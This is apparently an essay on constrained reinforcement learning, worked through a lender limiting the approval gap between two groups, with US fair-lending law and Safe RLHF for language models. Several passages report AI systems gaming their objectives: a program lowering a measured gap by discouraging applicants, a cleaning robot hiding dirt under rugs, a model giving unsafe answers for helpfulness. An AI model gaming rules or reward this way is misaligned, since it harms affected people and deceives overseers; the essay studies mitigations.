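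They also tested a *shield*, a filter that blocks any action that would break an obligation. In 24 random grids, a program that learned behind the shield while pursuing only reward never broke the rule. Without the shield, its policy would have had an average probability of compliance below 0.2. A lender that puts a compliance filter on top of a profit-seeking model is in a similar position, because the model itself has not learned the rule.

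Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, build the obligation into each step of learning. Their algorithm starts with a policy that meets the obligation. In each state, it discards every action that would make the probability of compliance too low, then switches to the best remaining action if that raises the return. They prove that it ends at a *local* optimum, a policy that no permitted change of action in a single state would improve. A better policy may still exist, and the lender whose program settled at (0.5, 0.4) had the same problem. The algorithm got stuck this way in one example with six states. Adding random choices helped, but with the harder of two obligations, even the best setting found the true optimum in only 42 of 100 runs. The method also considers only deterministic policies, although the best policy under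 a constraint may need randomness.

Formal languages can therefore express sequences, exceptions and degrees of certainty that a single cost cannot. But they can combine only statements that a program can already check, such as "the drone is over the playground" or "the gap exceeds 0.1". A program cannot check "the practice has a legitimate business justification", and adding a logical operator such as □ or ⊗ does not make it checkable.

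### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US anti-discrimination law has two main ideas. *Disparate treatment* means treating people differently because of race, sex or another protected characteristic, and courts examine the decision-maker's intent. *Disparate impact* means that a seemingly neutral practice harms one group more than others without a legitimate business justification, even if nobody intended it. A gap between the lender's branches suggests possible disparate impact, while a lower cut-off score for members of one group would be disparate treatment.

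The best-known numerical test in this area is the *four-fifths rule*. It divides the lower group's success rate by the higher group's and flags a result below 0.8. The lender approves 60% of applicants in A and 40% in B, so the ratio is 0.4 / 0.6, or about 0.67, and the lender fails the test. To pass with A's rate unchanged, it would need to approve at least 48% in B. The rule and a limit on the gap between the two rates can give different results, as these invented pairs show.

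| Approved in A | Approved in B | Gap | Gap at most 0.1? | Ratio | Ratio at least 0.8? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.20 | no | 0.67 | no |
| 60% | 50% | 0.10 | yes | 0.83 | yes |
| 15% | 5% | 0.10 | yes | 0.33 | no |
| 90% | 75% | 0.15 | no | 0.83 | yes |

The ratio also depends on which outcome the lender counts. If it approves 95% of applicants in A and 90% in B, the ratio of approval rates is 0.95, which easily passes the test, but it refuses B's applicants twice as often as A's. When approval rates are low, the result mostly reflects luck. If 50 people apply to each branch every month and each has a 10% chance of approval, the ratio will fall below 0.8 in about two months out of three.

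*Recommendations for Bias Mitigation Methods* (Waller, Rodrigues and Cocarascu, 2023) presents the 80% figure as the definition of unfairness in US non-discrimination law, and much of the technical literature has adopted it. Treating the figure as a rule of thumb is safer, because a ratio does not account for business justification, which is half of the legal idea.

Part of that other half can also be written as a constraint. Disparate-impact cases may depend on whether a less discriminatory practice would have served the same goal. The lender could search for one by minimising the gap subject to a minimum profit. Its current rates earn 0.52. The pair (0.55, 0.45) halves the gap and earns 0.515, about 1% less, and the pair (0.5, 0.5) removes the gap and earns 0.50, about 4% less. Neither pair qualifies if an alternative must preserve all of the profit, but both do if it may lose 5%. Whether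 an alternative qualifies therefore depends on the permitted loss of profit, which the law doesn't specify.

Approval rates also leave out people who never apply. Of B's 100 applicants, the lender refuses 60. If it changed its marketing so that 30 of those 60 no longer applied, it would approve 40 out of 70, or 57%. The gap with A would fall from 20 percentage points to 3 without any extra loans. A learning program that controlled both marketing and approvals might learn to do this just by maximizing its reward under the constraint. Alcaraz calls it *norm avoidance* when a learning program games its norms.

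### The law in December 2026

US credit law had a separate protection against such tactics: the prohibition on discouraging applicants in Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The prohibition had, for example, barred lenders from choosing not to market to Black communities, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, a press release from the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) (Rouzer, 2026). The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has now narrowed the prohibition.

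A final rule of April 22, 2026 narrowed Regulation B. The CFPB's summary, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, says the rule removes the "effects test" from the regulation and states that the act does not recognise disparate-impact liability. The discouragement provision now focuses on statements of intent to discriminate. Lenders may also no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to define who qualifies for a *special purpose credit program*, a scheme that offers credit to a disadvantaged group. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives July 21, 2026 as the effective date and says the agency received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed.

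The rule is an agency's interpretation of a statute. On October 29, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued to overturn it, the second such challenge according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* traces the credit rule to Executive Order 14281 of April 2025, which directed federal agencies to eliminate disparate impact from their guidance, regulations and enforcement. In December 2025 the Justice Department also removed disparate-impact liability from its regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability* (2026).

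Housing is different because the Supreme Court confirmed in *Inclusive Communities* in 2015 that people can bring disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act (NCSHA, *HUD Proposes Rescission of Disparate Impact Rule*). The federal housing department, HUD (2026), proposed in January to delete its rules on discriminatory effects and leave the question to the courts, but this would not undo the Court's decision. A mortgage lender could therefore still face disparate-impact claims under the Act, despite the federal change in credit rules.

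Several states are moving the other way. In December 2025, New Jersey adopted a disparate-impact rule for employment, housing, home lending and other fields. In September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general affirmed in guidance that civil rights protections in lending, housing, employment and other areas remain enforceable (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). A company that operates in several states may need a different constraint in each.

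On May 14, 2026, Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed a narrower replacement for the state's 2024 AI law. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026) describes a move away from a broad framework on "algorithmic discrimination" and impact assessments. The new duties cover disclosure, explanations after an adverse decision, correction of data and human review when automated technology materially influences a consequential decision about a consumer. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), they take effect on January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by the company x.AI delays them. Most of these duties govern procedure, so a program can check whether a lender sent a notice, but they set no limit on disparities for it to enforce.

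European law contains even less that can be written directly into a program. Waller and colleagues describe discrimination in EU law as highly dependent on context and hard to reduce to a metric. Many methods for reducing bias also need data on personal characteristics, which UK and EU data protection law requires organisations to justify collecting and storing. A lender without this data can only estimate the gap between groups that it is trying to limit.

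### When narrowing the gap is itself unlawful

The standing instruction from section 1, which lowers the cut-off in B whenever the gap grows too wide, is legally dangerous, although it is sensible control engineering. Each branch serves one demographic group, so an applicant with a score of 640 may get a loan in B on a day when an identical applicant in A does not, and the lender would be using disparate treatment to reduce disparate impact.

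*Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026) describes the association's argument that the surest way to avoid liability under the state rule is to make race-conscious choices, although federal law forbids creditors to consider race. According to the association, a challenger need not show that a gap between groups is large or statistically meaningful, and may rely on census figures instead of data on the lender's own applicants. The association also says that a business in housing or home lending must prove that it had no less discriminatory way to reach its goal. No judge had ruled on the association's claims by early September.

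The same lender can pass or fail a constraint depending on whether the constraint counts loans per applicant or per adult in the census. Suppose that 100 people from each of two groups apply and the lender approves 60 from each. Among applicants, the ratio of the two groups' rates is 1. If group A has 1,000 adults in the area and group B has 2,000, then 6% of A's adults and 3% of B's get a loan, so the ratio among all adults is 0.5.

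The conflict also arises in the UK, where the Equality Act makes it unlawful, except in special cases, to change a person's result according to a protected characteristic. Waller and colleagues point out that many methods for reducing bias do this, and they find that papers on these methods rarely discuss the legal risk.

The lender could lower the cut-off equally in both branches. If this raised each approval rate by ten percentage points, the lender would approve 70% in A and 50% in B and earn 0.50. The gap would still be 0.2, and the lender would earn no more than if it approved half the applicants in each branch. A better option is to improve the score itself, perhaps with information that shows which people without a credit history are reliable, and then apply one cut-off to everybody. Staff could compare several scoring formulas and choose one with a smaller gap. Group data would then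 influence the choice of formula but not the decision on any one applicant. This carries less legal risk than separate cut-offs, though a court might still ask why the lender chose that formula.

Live updating makes the dilemma worse. If an algorithm raises the weight on the gap after a week when the gap was too large, and group B's approvals go up as a result, the system log contains a dated record of the lender changing its decisions because of one group's results. The change also affects applicants before any lawyer has reviewed it.

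### Who sets the limit

Both papers on deontic logic have to choose a probability threshold, and both acknowledge that the logic doesn't supply it. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas would base it on a risk analysis and the level of risk stakeholders will accept. Makarova and Abbas observe that engineers often derive such thresholds from component failure rates and a wider argument about what is acceptable. This works for a drone, whose motors have known failure rates. Unequal lending has no comparable figure, because the size of an acceptable gap is a judgement about fairness, and evidence can only show the consequences of each choice.

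When a statute sets no numerical limit, a regulator could publish one, or the parties to a lawsuit could negotiate one, as they did over Meta's housing advertisements. Otherwise the lender picks its own, usually with its lawyers. The lender then has an interest in a loose limit. It also has some reason not to write one down, because a documented limit of 0.1 shows that it knowingly accepted a gap of 0.09. Waller and colleagues report that organisations often avoid collecting protected characteristics because they worry, sometimes mistakenly, that using them to audit their systems may be unlawful.

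A lender that chooses a number can at least make the choice open to challenge by recording which duty the limit represents, which people it counts, why it chose 0.1 over 0.05, and who has the authority to change it. The record also has to include the date and jurisdiction. A limit written in 2024 to satisfy the federal effects test will still be running after the law changes in July 2026, and the program can't detect that change from its data.

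## How a constraint becomes a weight on the reward

The lender's most profitable rates, 0.6 in A and 0.4 in B, earn 0.52 a month but break the limit of 0.1 on the gap. To find the most profitable pair within the limit, the lender can use a method that goes back to the eighteenth-century mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange. The lender subtracts the gap times a weight from its profit, finds the pair of rates that maximizes the result, and adjusts the weight until the gap is exactly 0.1.

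### The lender's solution

The constrained problem is

$$\max_{a,b}\; 1.2a - a^2 + 0.8b - b^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad a - b \le 0.1.$$

The rule also forbids B's rate to exceed A's by more than 0.1, but nothing pushes the lender in that direction, so that half of the rule can be left out. The combined score, or *Lagrangian*, is the profit minus a charge:

$$L(a,b,\lambda) = 1.2a - a^2 + 0.8b - b^2 - \lambda\,(a - b - 0.1)$$

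The multiplier λ is zero or positive. The term in brackets is the gap minus the limit, so the score falls when the gap is above the limit and rises a little when the gap is below it.

For a given λ, the best rates are those where a slight change in either one leaves the score the same. Setting the two derivatives to zero gives 1.2 − 2*a* − λ = 0 and 0.8 − 2*b* + λ = 0, and therefore

$$a = 0.6 - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}, \qquad b = 0.4 + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}, \qquad \text{gap} = 0.2 - \lambda.$$

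When λ = 0.1, the gap is 0.1. The lender approves 55% of applicants in A and 45% in B, and it earns 0.515. Changing the approval rate in only one branch, to reach (0.5, 0.4) or (0.6, 0.5), would earn 0.51. Two small changes lose less profit than one large one because each profit curve is nearly flat at its top. The method finds the most profitable way to comply, which here includes fewer loans in A. Someone who thinks no group should lose loans would have to add that as a further constraint.

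### The multiplier as a price

For any other limit d between 0 and 0.2, the same steps give λ = 0.2 − d and a profit of 0.52 − (0.2 − d)²/2. The slope of that profit with respect to d is also 0.2 − d, so λ is the rate at which the lender's profit grows as the limit is relaxed. Economists call this a *shadow price*. At d = 0.1, λ is 0.1, so relaxing the limit to 0.11 should add about 0.001 to profit. The exact gain is 0.00095.

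The price rises as the limit tightens. Narrowing the gap from 0.20 to 0.19 costs the lender 0.00005 a month, and narrowing it from 0.01 to zero costs 0.00195, or 39 times as much. These figures help in judging whether a less discriminatory practice was affordable. A multiplier of zero means that the lender would have stayed within the limit anyway.

### The alternating update

A learning program doesn't know the two profit formulas, but it can measure the gap. It alternates between two steps: improve the policy under the current λ, then adjust λ by the size of the violation,

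$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\text{gap} - 0.1)\big),$$

where η is a step size. With η = 0.5 and a start at zero, the lender's first four months look like this if it finds the best rates for each λ.

| Month | λ | Rate in A | Rate in B | Gap | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.600 | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0.5200 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.575 | 0.425 | 0.150 | 0.5188 |
| 3 | 0.075 | 0.563 | 0.438 | 0.125 | 0.5172 |
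| 4 | 0.0875 | 0.556 | 0.444 | 0.1125 | 0.5162 |

The distance to the solution halves every month. (Too large a step makes the multiplier overshoot, as discussed in a later section.) But the gap is above 0.1 in each of these months, so a regulator who checked any of them would find a violation. Ramirez and colleagues note that programmers typically start multipliers at zero. A lender under a legal duty might do better to start at λ = 0.2, where the gap is zero, and let the multiplier fall. The gap would then rise to 0.05 and then 0.075, staying within the limit throughout, at a small cost in profit.

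For a CMDP with several limits, the problem becomes

$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; J_R(\pi) - \sum_i \lambda_i \big(J_{C_i}(\pi) - d_i\big).$$

The inner minimum enforces the limits because a large enough λ makes the score of any policy that breaks one arbitrarily low, so only permitted policies can have the highest score. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler, 2026) describes the practical advantage, which is that the program can subtract λ times the cost from each step's reward and pass the result to any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. After each episode, it adjusts λ by the amount the episode's cost was over or under budget.

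A fixed penalty is the same method with a step size of zero, so the multiplier never changes. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, found this pattern in three methods for protecting policies against distorted inputs. Each adds a robustness term whose weight programmers choose by trial and then keep fixed. Updating the weight during training replaces this hard choice with the choice of a step size, which matters less. Ramirez and colleagues tested this on a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. None of the fixed weights they tried produced an average of 70%, but the adaptive method did so with step sizes that differed by orders of magnitude.

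### Visit frequencies and the duality gap

The update searches for the right multiplier, and it is not obvious that a right one exists. For each λ, let D(λ) be the highest score that any pair of rates can reach. For the lender,

$$D(\lambda) = 0.52 - 0.1\lambda + \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda^2.$$

This is never less than the best permitted profit, because the charge on a permitted pair is zero or negative. The *dual problem* is to find the λ that makes this upper bound as low as possible. Here the solution is λ = 0.1, where D = 0.515, which equals the profit of the best permitted pair. In other problems the lowest bound may be higher than the most a permitted choice can earn, and the difference is the *duality gap*. The lender's problem has no gap because its profit curves bend downward everywhere. Returns in reinforcement learning generally don't have this shape as functions of the policy.

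Even so, Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, prove that the gap is zero for CMDPs, provided that the rewards are bounded and some policy meets every limit with room to spare. Their proof replaces the policy with the frequencies at which it visits each combination of state and action:

$$\rho(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, P_\pi(s_t = s,\, a_t = a)$$

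Early visits count more because of discounting, and the factor 1 − γ makes the frequencies add up to one. The return is then a plain weighted sum,

$$J_R(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a} \rho(s,a)\, r(s,a),$$

and each cost has the same form. The frequencies also have to be consistent, since the system can only be in a state if it started there or arrived from another one. With μ for the starting distribution, this means

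$$\sum_a \rho(s',a) = (1-\gamma)\,\mu(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\rho(s,a) \quad \text{for every } s'.$$

All these expressions are linear in ρ, so the CMDP is a linear program. Its solution gives the policy, which takes each action in a state with probability equal to that action's share of the visits to the state.

Linearity allows policies to be mixed. Suppose one policy earns 0.52 with a difference in approval rates of 0.2, and another earns 0.50 with no difference. Some policy has visit frequencies halfway between theirs, and it earns 0.51 with an average difference of 0.1. The best return, plotted against the limit on this difference, therefore never falls below a straight line between two of its points, which rules out a duality gap.

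The proof requires costs that add up step by step, so it does not cover the equal-opportunity limits of Deng and colleagues, which multiply unknowns together. It also does not automatically extend to a policy that must respect its limits under every plausible model of the world, such as the policy of a lender that plans for the worst case in repayment. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example with an uncertain transition probability, where the duality gap disappears once the range of possible values shrinks to a single number.

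Real programs also use neural networks, which can't represent every policy. Paternain and colleagues bound the resulting loss by a multiple of ε/(1 − γ), where ε is the network's worst error in imitating a policy. The bound is ten times looser at γ = 0.99 than at 0.9, and it also loosens as the multipliers grow. In their simulation, an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding an unsafe bridge with 99% probability. The duality gap vanished when the program found the exact best route for each multiplier. But a very coarse policy, which had to treat large blocks of squares alike, never learned the task. They concede that most networks in use don't meet the theorem's assumptions, because they output only an average action and perhaps its spread.

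Mixing may be unavailable for other reasons, such as a company's refusal to randomise. Ramirez and colleagues give a small example of how fixed weights can then fail. The task is to minimise cos *x* for *x* between 0 and 90 degrees, subject to sin *x* ≤ 0.5, and the answer is 30 degrees. If a penalty of *c* sin *x* replaces the constraint, no weight *c* gives that answer. For every weight below 1, the minimum is at 90 degrees, which violates the limit. For every weight above 1, it is at 0, where sin *x* is further below the limit than it needs to be.

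### When no fixed weight gives the right policy

With a zero duality gap, some multiplier gives the right value of the return, but the program may still be unable to find the right policy from it. Suppose the lender's software offers only two settings: (0.6, 0.4), which earns 0.52, and (0.5, 0.5), which earns 0.50. With an average limit of 0.1 on the gap, the lender should use each setting half the time. The weighted scores, leaving out the constant, are 0.52 − 0.2λ and 0.50. The program always picks the unequal setting when λ is below 0.1 and the equal one when λ is above it. At exactly 0.1, every mix of the two settings has the same score, so maximizing the score doesn't single out the even split.

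*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows the same thing with an agent that monitors two regions. The agent must spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the rest as possible at a place between them. Tossing a coin at every step solves the problem. If both regions have weights below 1, the agent returns to the middle at every opportunity and spends half its time there, which leaves too little for the regions. If one region's weight is above 1 and larger than the other's, the agent stays in that region forever. If both weights are 1, every policy scores the same.

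Their remedy is to make the multiplier part of the state. During training, the program samples many combinations of state and multiplier and learns the best action for each, which is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. After release, the policy's parameters stay fixed while the multiplier keeps changing with the measured results. If the agent has visited a region too little, that region's multiplier rises until the policy sends the agent there. The multiplier thus records how far the agent has fallen behind on each requirement.

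In the lender's two-setting version, with a step size of 0.5 and ties going to the more profitable setting, the multiplier rises from 0 to 0.05 to 0.10 to 0.15. The program then switches to equal rates, and the multiplier drops back to 0.10. After that, the program alternates between the two settings each month.

Assuming that some policy can exceed every requirement by some margin, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the long-run averages under this scheme meet every requirement with probability one. They also prove that the average reward comes within a small distance of the best possible, proportional to the step size. In a larger test with four regions and required shares of 20%, 15%, 10% and 5%, all 100 runs met the requirements. The usual alternating method also switches policies, but it has to relearn each one. In one of their runs, it took about 8,000 rounds of experience to respond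 after the multiplier crossed the threshold, and the violation grew in the meantime.

In the terms of section 1, this is a fixed policy that reacts to a running measurement, so an examiner can test it before release. But the theorem doesn't guarantee anything about a particular month. The lender above has a gap of 0.2 every other month for as long as it operates, so the scheme works for a limit on the average gap but violates one that applies at every step.

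### Other ways to stay within a limit

Constrained Policy Optimization, which Achiam and colleagues published in 2017, restricts how far each update may move the policy. The program looks only at policies close to the current one and picks the best of those that appear to satisfy the constraint. It can estimate their returns and costs from data it already has, because a small change in the policy only slightly changes which states the system visits. Andam and colleagues quote the underlying bound. The estimate is wrong by at most

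$$\frac{2\gamma\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2} \times (\text{average distance between the old and new policies}),$$

where ε is the largest one-step gain or loss that the new policy brings in any state. The fraction is 180ε for γ = 0.9 and 19,800ε for γ = 0.99. The method therefore offers some assurance at each update, which a multiplier does not, but for a lender that cares about distant effects the guarantee is very loose unless the steps are tiny.

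*Projection* lets the program take any step and then moves the result back to the nearest permitted point. The lender's starting pair, (0.6, 0.4), projects onto (0.55, 0.45), which is also the best permitted pair. The two coincide here because both profit curves bend equally, but in general they can differ. In *Selection as Power*, de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz (2026), of the bank Santander, use projection in a system that learns which of several AI agents should handle a financial task. Without limits, repeated rewards led the system to choose one agent every time. When they projected each update onto a set fixed by people outside the learning process, which capped any one agent's share, the system kept learning and stayed within the cap. It can also raise an alarm or stop whenever the projection has to correct a step. Their simulations assume a perfect judge of every answer. The cap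 applies to the system's own selection probabilities, which a program can compute. A limit on what happens to borrowers is harder to project onto, because nobody can list which settings of a large network satisfy it.

A *filter*, like the drone's shield in section 3, blocks individual actions. This works when a single action can break the rule, but no single loan creates a gap. A lender could block approvals in A whenever the running gap reaches 0.1, but an applicant's result would then depend on her group and the day she applied.

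Sometimes the limit stays the same while the definition of the cost changes, as when a regulator decides that withdrawn applications count as refusals. Girstl and colleagues use the idea of visit frequencies to avoid retraining everything. Their program learns which features each action will lead to and, separately, the cost of each feature. When the definition changes, it can update the second part, a single matrix, in a few interactions. They tested it on navigation in a simple grid world, where it performed comparably to established methods.

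### Steering a finished policy

Siddique and colleagues go further and leave the original policy untouched. They start from a policy π that another program trained to maximise total reward, and as it runs they adjust the action probabilities it produces according to the welfare each action would lead to. They measure welfare with one of the Gini functions from section 2.

The calculation needs a running total of what each person or group has received. If two people have received 10 and 2 so far, the next unit should go to the second, and if they have received 2 and 10, it should go to the first, even when everything else about the situation is the same. Siddique and colleagues therefore add the vector of totals, R, to the state, and train a small network, called QFair, to estimate the future welfare Q that follows from each action. It learns from recordings of the original policy with some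 random actions mixed in. The new policy is

$$\pi'(a \mid s, R) \;\propto\; \pi(a \mid s)\,\exp\!\big(Q(s,R,a)/\beta\big).$$

In the theory, β is the multiplier on a constraint that limits how far the new policy may depart from the old one. No constraint limits inequality. In practice, the operator sets a number for how strongly the fairness scores count, and that number is a fixed utility weight.

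In a simulation of sea otters and the abalone they eat, the steered policies kept the two populations more equal than any other method, including policies trained for fairness from the start, and total reward stayed competitive. The results were much weaker in a simulation with four crops to harvest. These results are averages for one of the three algorithms tested.

| Policy | Total reward | From the most-harvested crop | From the least-harvested crop |
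|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for total reward | 700 | 700 | 0.01 |
| The same policy, steered | 804 | 724 | 0.03 |
| Trained for fairness | 483 | 203 | 52 |

Siddique and colleagues describe their method as both fair and efficient. The table supports the second claim better than the first, since 90% of the steered policy's reward still came from one crop. This is probably because the original policy rarely went near the other patches. Multiplying a probability close to zero by a moderate factor leaves it close to zero, and QFair had few recordings to learn the value of those patches from. A lender whose old policy almost never approved a certain kind of applicant could expect the same problem. Steering is attractive when a rule changes and there is no time to retrain, but the lender would still have to measure the gap afterwards and adjust the steering strength, either by hand or automatically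 with a multiplier.

### The same mechanism in language models

Developers of language models train them partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which they prefer, and the language model learns to write answers that the reward model rates highly. Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, separates helpfulness from harm. One model predicts a reward r for helpfulness and another a cost c for harmfulness, and the training problem is a constrained one:

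$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[c] \le \tau$$

The middle term keeps the model close to its starting version, and τ is the limit. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) describes how the program updates the language model and λ together, just as the lender updates its rates and the weight on its constraint. The paper's own method returns to a fixed penalty.

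Other work from 2025 and 2026 mostly keeps the constraint and changes how to enforce it. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) points to the memory and computation that Safe RLHF needs to train three models, and combines the multiplier with a method that learns more directly from people's comparisons. Some of this work also replaces the limit on average harm, because a model can meet it while giving a few very harmful answers. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) describes one successor that requires the limit to hold with high confidence and another that constrains the whole distribution of harm.

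Chittepu and colleagues freeze the language model and search only for λ. They show that average harm never increases as λ rises, so a program can find the right value by repeatedly halving the range, using a small calibration set of prompts and sample answers. The system then writes several answers to each question and returns the one with the highest r − λc. This improved the balance between helpfulness and harm and performed nearly as well as methods that retrain the model. The link between λ and the limit is exact only when the system scores complete answers. It becomes a rule of thumb if the scores guide the text word by word, and it may fail if users ask questions unlike those in the calibration set.

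The alternating method has a form of the difficulty that Calvo-Fullana and colleagues found with fixed weights. It may satisfy a constraint on average over many rounds, but a company releases one model, usually the last. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) modifies the updates so that the last model is near the solution.

### The objection that a penalty is a price

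The objection to a fixed penalty (section 1) is that a program can trade it against profit. Ramirez and colleagues give the example of a language model that must produce no unsafe answers but produces a few because they make it slightly more helpful. Similarly, a lender with a fixed weight of 0.05 settles at a gap of 0.15.

A fixed penalty can be enough to enforce a constraint if it exceeds the most reward a violation could bring. In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) simulated a cleaning robot that gained a point whenever a sensor stopped detecting a patch of dirt. The robot learned to cover dirt with rugs and delivered none to the bin. With a fixed penalty of 2 for each covered patch, covering always lost a point, and the trained robot stopped doing it and delivered two of the four patches. Setting such a penalty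 requires knowing the most reward a violation can bring, which is easy in a five-by-five grid but hard in a loan market.

An adaptive multiplier works without that knowledge. It rises for as long as the gap stays above 0.1, however profitable the gap is. If business in B worsened so that the 0.8 in its profit formula became 0.7, a weight fixed at 0.1 would allow a gap of 0.15, while an adaptive weight would rise to 0.15 and bring the gap back to 0.1. This answers the objection well if the multiplier has time to rise. Until then, the lender profits from the violation, and a higher multiplier in the fifth month doesn't help the people refused in the first. The answer is also weaker for limits on averages, because a month below the limit reduces the penalty for a later violation.

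If no policy satisfies the constraints, the multipliers grow without limit and the violation remains. Programmers often cap the multipliers for numerical reasons. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restricts the multiplier to a range with a fixed maximum in its language-model experiments, and Chittepu and colleagues also search within a bounded range. A cap does no harm if it is above the multiplier needed to satisfy the constraint. With a cap of 0.06, however, the lender's gap would stay at 0.14, and its program would again be using a fixed weight.

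Finally, the multiplier responds only to the gap that the lender measures. Osei could prove that the robot's penalties matched its violations exactly, because in every episode the sensor's count of cleaned patches equals the true deliveries plus the violations. Lending has no such identity, so if the lender shrinks the measured gap by discouraging applicants, as in section 3, the multiplier falls to zero even though nobody in B has gained a loan.

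## What it means for a policy to satisfy a constraint

The lender from section 4 that alternates monthly between unequal rates (0.6 and 0.4) and equal ones meets an average limit of 0.1 on the gap, but it breaks the same limit in half of all months. People who claim that a policy "satisfies the constraint" may mean any of four things:

- On average: the expected cost of an episode is within the limit, $\mathbb{E}[C] \le d$. For the lender, an episode is one month and C is that month's gap.
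- In every episode: C ≤ d each time, with no credit for good months.
- With high probability: an algorithm chose the policy $\hat\pi$ from a sample of data, and $P\big(J_C(\hat\pi) \le d\big) \ge 1-\delta$, where δ is a small probability of failure.
- Throughout learning: $J_C(\pi_k) \le d$ for every policy $\pi_k$ that the program uses, from the first day to the last.

The high-probability guarantee applies to the average gap. It does not mean that the gap stays within the limit in 95% of months. A lender that used the unequal rates in 45% of months would have an average gap of 0.09. Given enough data, it could show with 99% confidence that this average is below the limit of 0.1, even though the gap would exceed 0.1 in those months.

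### Single episodes

One way to rule out such trades is to set the limit to zero. If the cost can never be negative, satisfying the constraint on average then requires zero cost in every episode. *SB-TRPO* (2025) argues for a zero limit wherever a robot must never enter an unsafe state, because any positive limit permits some violations and requires someone to choose an arbitrary level of acceptable risk.

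The lender can't demand a gap of exactly zero every month, but it can apply the same idea to the excess over 0.1:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C - 0.1,\; 0)\big] \le 0$$

A month without a gap now earns no credit. The alternating lender has an average excess of 0.05 and fails.

Moghimi and Ávila Pires built a learning method for limits like this one in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026). They call ordinary CMDP limits *risk-neutral*, since only the average matters, and theirs *risk-sensitive*. Their method adds the cost so far to the state, so the policy can account for its remaining budget. Because the excess is never negative, the usual update could raise the multiplier but never lower it, so they subtract a small tolerance at each update. They also vary the budget at random during training, so an operator can change the limit afterwards without retraining.

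The experiments tested several versions on a simulated car that must reach goals while avoiding hazards, with a limit of 25 units of cost per episode.

| What the limit applies to | Return | Average cost | Episodes over budget | Average cost when over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 34.0 | 24.4 | 36% | 46.0 |
| Excess over the budget | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9% | 31.4 |
| Excess, trained for this budget only | 30.1 | 2.9 | 0.7% | 33.3 |
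| Average cost, ordinary multiplier method | 36.7 | 19.2 | 29% | 48.1 |

The first two versions differ only in the limit. The risk-sensitive version's return is 2% lower than the other's, and it breaks the budget a quarter as often. Its return is about 9% lower than that of the ordinary multiplier method. None of the versions achieved the zero excess that the formula requires, and Moghimi and Ávila Pires offer no theoretical guarantee that theirs would.

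Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, studied the same problem in Craftax, a survival game in which killing harmless creatures is an easy way to get food. They allowed one kill per episode and gave each episode a score of its own:

$$u = \sigma\big(12\,(1.5 - v)\big)\,R - v$$

Here R is the episode's return, v is the number of kills, and σ is a function that switches smoothly between 0 and 1. An episode with a return of 35 and one kill scores 33.9. With two kills, σ switches and the score drops to −1.9, whatever happens in other episodes.

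They compared this method with two alternatives, a multiplier on the average number of kills and a fixed weight, and chose agents with nearly equal mean returns.

| Training method | Mean return | Episodes with more than one kill | Mean kills in the worst tenth of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for each episode | 34.2 | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| Multiplier on the average | 34.3 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Fixed weight | 35.3 | 13.8% | 2.20 |

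The multiplier method has a slightly longer tail of violations here than the per-episode score. The difference was much larger in a second task, where the agents could cut only a limited amount of wood. At matched returns, the multiplier agent committed more than one violation in 55% of episodes, compared with 10% for the per-episode agent. The second task is weaker evidence, though, because one training run collapsed and the agents had less to gain from a violation.

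A graph of mean return against mean violations would not have shown any of this. Both quantities are weighted sums of the visit frequencies from section 4, so methods with fixed weights can reach the same points on the graph. Singh and colleagues also gave a fixed-weight agent the same running totals the per-episode agent could observe, but its tail did not shrink to match. The improvement therefore came from the objective, not the extra information.

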